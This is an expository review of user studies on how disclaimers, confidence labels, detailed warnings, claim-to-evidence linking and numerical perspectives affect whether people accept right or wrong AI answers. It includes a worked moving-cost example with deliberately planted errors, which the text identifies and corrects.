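A warning that makes people doubt an AI system will probably lead them to reject more wrong numbers, but may also lead them to reject more right ones. A good remedy helps people tell the two apart, lowering acceptance of wrong numbers more than acceptance of right ones.

Extra caution can still be worth having when discrimination stays the same. Suppose a warning lowers both rates equally. If a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer and R the loss from rejecting a right one, the warning does more good than harm when

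(1 − a) × L > a × R

If the AI is right 90% of the time, general caution helps only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the AI is right half the time, as in many experiments, caution helps as long as accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Experiments with many planted errors therefore make general caution look more useful than it would be with a good system.

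In Kim's experiment, links to sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers and slightly raised acceptance of right ones. Arguments for and against an answer showed the same pattern in Palod's study, though that could be due to chance.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three remedies on 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed glass jars. Nobody could look up the jar counts because the researchers had taken the photographs and counted the contents themselves.

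Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o with an explanation, and answered again. Good and bad advice were equally common. One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. A second group saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. For the fourth group, the explanation ended before giving the answer. With the jars, it left out the last calculation, so people had to do it themselves to find out the AI's estimate.

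In the jar task, Bo and colleagues counted advice as good if it was closer to the true count than the person's own first guess. For a jar of 403 chickpeas, an estimate of 300 is good advice for someone who guessed 200, although 300 is also wrong. The researchers used several definitions of acceptance. In the jar results below, people accepted the advice if they moved more than halfway from their first guess to the AI's estimate.

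| What changed in the advice | Logic: good and bad advice accepted | Logic: discrimination | Jars: good and bad advice accepted | Jars: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% and 56% | 10 points | 80% and 61% | 19 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% and 44% | 27 points | 74% and 53% | 21 points |
| Highlighting | 52% and 38% | 14 points | 80% and 58% | 22 points |
| Answer withheld | 58% and 37% | 21 points | 45% and 45% | 0 points |

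(These rates leave out cases where the person's first answer already agreed with the AI's.)

On the logic questions, all three remedies reduced acceptance of bad advice, but only the disclaimer did so without also reducing acceptance of good advice. Highlighting lowered acceptance of bad advice by 18 points and of good advice by 14, although the 14-point drop wasn't statistically significant. If both effects are real, highlighting causes more additional rejections of good advice than of bad advice when the AI is right in more than 18 / (18 + 14) = 56% of the cases where it disagrees with people. For withheld answers, the threshold is 70%.

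The disclaimer's apparent success could easily be chance. Bo and colleagues judged the remedies by dividing the acceptance rate for good advice by the rate for bad advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on the logic questions (p = 0.04), but this was the only significant result among twelve such comparisons across the two tasks.

A ratio can also rise because people accept less advice of both kinds. When Bo and colleagues counted only people who adopted the AI's jar estimate almost completely, the disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.45 to 1.91. Acceptance of bad advice fell from 32% to 21%, but acceptance of good advice also fell, from 47% to 39%, so discrimination, the gap between the two, rose by only 3 points. By the same definition, highlighting cut acceptance of good advice from 47% to 30% and reduced discrimination from 15 points to 7.

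Withholding the answer makes advice harder to use without making an error easier to see, and it worked badly with the jars. Many people seem to have ignored the advice rather than finish the calculation, and Bo and colleagues suggest that finishing it took more effort than people thought the advice was worth. The paper reports p = 0.17 for the fall from 80% to 45% in the table. That value may be a misprint, because the paper reports p < 0.001 for a smaller fall, from 91% to 67%, when any movement toward the advice counts.

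The remedy that took people the most time was therefore not the best one. Bo and colleagues divided the time people spent with the advice by the time they had spent on the question beforehand. The disclaimer hardly changed this ratio. Highlighting increased it significantly, and withholding the answer nearly doubled it on the jar task. None of the remedies significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

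The researchers used the disclaimer to ask people to verify the advice, but they had also asked them not to consult anything else, so any benefit must have come from thinking again. Participants also saw only four pieces of advice each, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears every time. The ban on outside help may also explain why highlighting had less effect here than in the SUV experiment, where coloured numbers worked mainly by prompting people to ask again.

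### Confidence labels

A confidence label can mark which answers are doubtful, unlike a disclaimer that is the same under every answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, which was either right or wrong.

The answers were about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2-kilogram block pushed with 4 newtons, and the dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol. The last two were numerical. The wrong physics answer came from multiplying the two numbers instead of dividing them, which gave 8 metres per second squared instead of 2. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

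Some participants saw a label of high or low confidence, some saw a percentage (85% or 30%), and others saw source icons, with or without a sentence about how much the sources agreed. A control group saw only the answer. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so wrong answers often had a high-confidence label.

Before learning whether the chatbot was right, people rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. Answers shown with high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those shown with low confidence 3.62. The confidence shown therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

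Warren and colleagues found no sign that the labels affected right and wrong answers differently. If the two effects add up, labels that always matched the truth would double the gap between right and wrong answers to about 0.3 points, which is still small on a five-point scale. Labels unrelated to the truth would leave the gap unchanged, and labels that were often wrong would narrow it, so the benefit of confidence labels is limited by how well the system can detect its own errors.

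People may also misread a confidence label. In interviews with eight AI users, some took "85%" as the probability that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't have to. Readers like her would have less reason to check a wrong figure if it were labeled with high confidence.

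The experiment measured people's impressions rather than their reliance on the chatbot. They saw a picture of a chatbot, which they could not question, and had no decision to make. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found no significant differences in rated accuracy between any of the designs, including the one with no indicator. The effects might be larger when people have to act on an answer, but this study gives no evidence of that.

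### Warnings about what can go wrong

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini already display a short note that AI can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, asked whether more detailed warnings would work better for health questions. Of their 500 American participants, 116 saw only the short note. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a bad health answer and what was wrong with it. Some of them also read about how language models work, for example that they produce text by probability.

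Everyone then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot. On a five-point scale, trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 among people who had seen only the short note and 2.73 among those who had read the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect.

The cards didn't make people more confident about when to use AI: confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants commented that people should verify important information, but they rarely mentioned what they would verify or how. In an exploratory analysis, the cards seemed to raise confidence only among people who did well on two questions about AI.

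Participants in this study did not have to tell right answers from wrong ones, so lower trust could mean that people would reject more wrong doses, more right doses, or both. A warning that chatbots can invent facts doesn't help a reader decide whether 100 mg or 500 mg is the invented dose. The examples may have been more useful than the general message, since one participant thought some of the answers were fine until the cards explained the problems.

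### Linking each claim to its evidence

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) gives readers much more specific help. It splits an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. It also shows which of the answer's claims have no match and which of the papers' claims the answer left out.

Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on four papers about Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. The study therefore compared detailed evidence with ordinary citations and did not test an interface without evidence.

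| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI's draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust in the AI and usability were significantly lower with PaperTrail. People still kept about as much of the AI's text, and the differences in editing and confidence were not significant.

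This doesn't show that they missed as many errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted how many words people changed, not whether the changes made the text more accurate. This measure is almost useless for wrong numbers. If a draft has 200 words after the researchers remove common ones like "the", correcting one wrong figure lowers the similarity score only from 1 to 0.995. A person could correct the most important error and still appear to have relied on the AI almost completely.

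Lack of time may also have kept people from acting on their doubts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggested about 20 minutes for each draft, and more than half the participants complained of time pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Some found the system very slow. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they had rushed through without using the features and others because the delays had kept them from engaging.

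A reader who treated every unmatched figure as wrong would reject some correct ones, because the software can fail to recognise a claim in a paper. When the researchers tested this step on two existing collections of scientific claims, the software recovered 62% of the claims in one, which they suspect contains errors, and 88% in the other.

### Sentences that put a figure in perspective

The most promising results for prose come from work on news articles. *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) tested "perspectives", short sentences that restate a figure as a ratio, as a rank or in different units. In three experiments with more than 3,200 people, perspectives substantially improved readers' ability to remember figures, estimate ones they had not read, and notice figures that the researchers had altered.

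A perspective, such as the cost per person, could expose an error. Suppose an article says a new national museum in the United States costs $40 billion when the true figure is $40 million. Both numbers are large, so a reader may not notice the mistake. Divided among about 340 million people, the true cost is about 12 cents per person and the false one about $118. Few readers know what a museum costs, but $118 per person sounds like too much.

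A perspective depends on the figure, unlike the causes in the rent paragraph. If the figure is a thousand times too large, the cost per person will be too, and the reader has a second chance to notice the error.

Perspectives should help readers detect altered figures without making them more suspicious of correct ones, or should at least raise suspicion of false figures more than of correct ones. A true figure can be surprising, and restating it in familiar terms may make it more so. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (2023) also says that perspectives substantially help readers spot errors, but it summarises the earlier experiments on this point rather than repeating them.

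Perspectives probably work best on errors of scale, such as a yearly electricity cost given as a monthly one. The false rent of €1,380 is harder to catch this way. For a tenant with a monthly income of €3,000, it is 46% of income, while the true rent of €1,140 is 38%. Both are believable, so the tenant would need the rent survey to tell which is right.

Who writes the sentence also matters. If an editor works out the cost per person from official accounts, it will contradict a false total in the article. If an AI system works it out from its own false total, the result will agree with the error, and readers will notice only if it seems absurd. *Comparing scalable strategies* also describes an earlier user study in which the most common problem with automatically generated perspectives was that they did not fit.

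Rounding may help readers make such comparisons. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, gave people news stories with either exact or round figures. Those who read the round figures later gave answers closer to the exact values than those who had read the exact values. The experiment tested memory and estimation, not whether people believed the figures. An exact figure is still easier to find in a source, so an answer could give a rounded figure in the text and the exact one in a table.

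### An answer rewritten for checking

Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot how much money it takes to move into a two-room flat, and it answers:

"You'll need about €6,590. Landlords in the town usually ask for a deposit on top of the first month's rent, and you'll also have to hire a van, so moving in costs far more than a normal month."

The reasons are sensible, but the reader has nothing to add up or look up. The same answer could instead show where the total comes from:

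| Item | Calculation | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month's rent | 1 month × €1,380 per month | €1,380 | Town rent survey 2025, row "three-room flats" |
| Deposit | 3 months × €1,380 per month | €4,140 | Sample lease on the town's website |
| Van | 2 days × €85 per day | €170 | None (estimate) |
| Total | €1,380 + €4,140 + €170 | €6,590 | |

The three amounts add up to €5,690, so the chatbot has swapped two digits in the total. The rent is also wrong, because €1,380 is the average for three-room flats. With the right rent of €1,140, the total is 4 × €1,140 + €170 = €4,730. A tenant who corrects only the addition still gets a total that is €960 too high.

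Suppose also that most flats in the town come without a kitchen, which the chatbot doesn't mention.

| Error | With the paragraph | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| The total is €900 more than the items | Hidden | Visible to anyone who adds three numbers |
| The rent is for three-room flats | Hidden | Visible to anyone who reads the row name, if the chatbot copied it correctly |
| The van price may be invented | Hidden, because no price appears | The reader can see that it has no source, but not whether it is right |
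| The cost of a kitchen is missing | Hidden | Still hidden |

If the chatbot had labelled the row "two-room flats", the tenant would have to open the survey to find the mistake. The missing kitchen is even harder to notice, since nothing in the table draws attention to it.

The table takes longer to read than the paragraph, but adding three numbers takes only a few seconds. A program could do the addition and flag a total that doesn't match, but it could not determine whether the tenant needs to buy a kitchen.

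### When readers take the working as proof

The main objection to showing the working is that readers may be impressed by it and not check it. The physics question in Warren's study gives some reason to worry. Both versions of the answer set out a formula, the given values and each step, but the wrong version misstated Newton's second law as acceleration equals mass times force. A reader could have noticed the error without knowing the law, because under this formula the same push would make a heavier block speed up more.

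People rated the physics answers higher than the others for giving them enough information to judge accuracy. The physics average, which includes people who saw the wrong formula, was 3.54 out of 5, compared with 3.37 for gardening and 3.31 for medicine. The three topics differ in many other ways, so the working shown in the physics answers may not be the reason for their higher rating. But among participants who saw some indication of confidence, the researchers found no sign that people told right answers from wrong ones better in physics than in the other topics.

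The experiments on apartment prices and mazes suggest that showing the working can help readers notice an error or keep them from noticing it, depending partly on how easy the working is to check.

The same table could help readers reject one kind of error and make them more likely to accept another. Suppose tenants who see the paragraph accept 80% of right totals and 70% of wrong ones. With the table, a third of tenants add up the amounts and accept any total that matches. The rest don't check, and accept 90% of totals because the tidy layout impresses them.

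| Total | Accepted with the paragraph | Accepted with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 93% |
| Wrong because of the addition | 70% | 60% |
| Wrong because of the rent | 70% | 93% |

With the table, tenants would reject more totals that were added incorrectly but fewer that were based on the wrong rent. An experiment that tested only one of these errors would therefore find the table either helpful or harmful, depending on which error it used.
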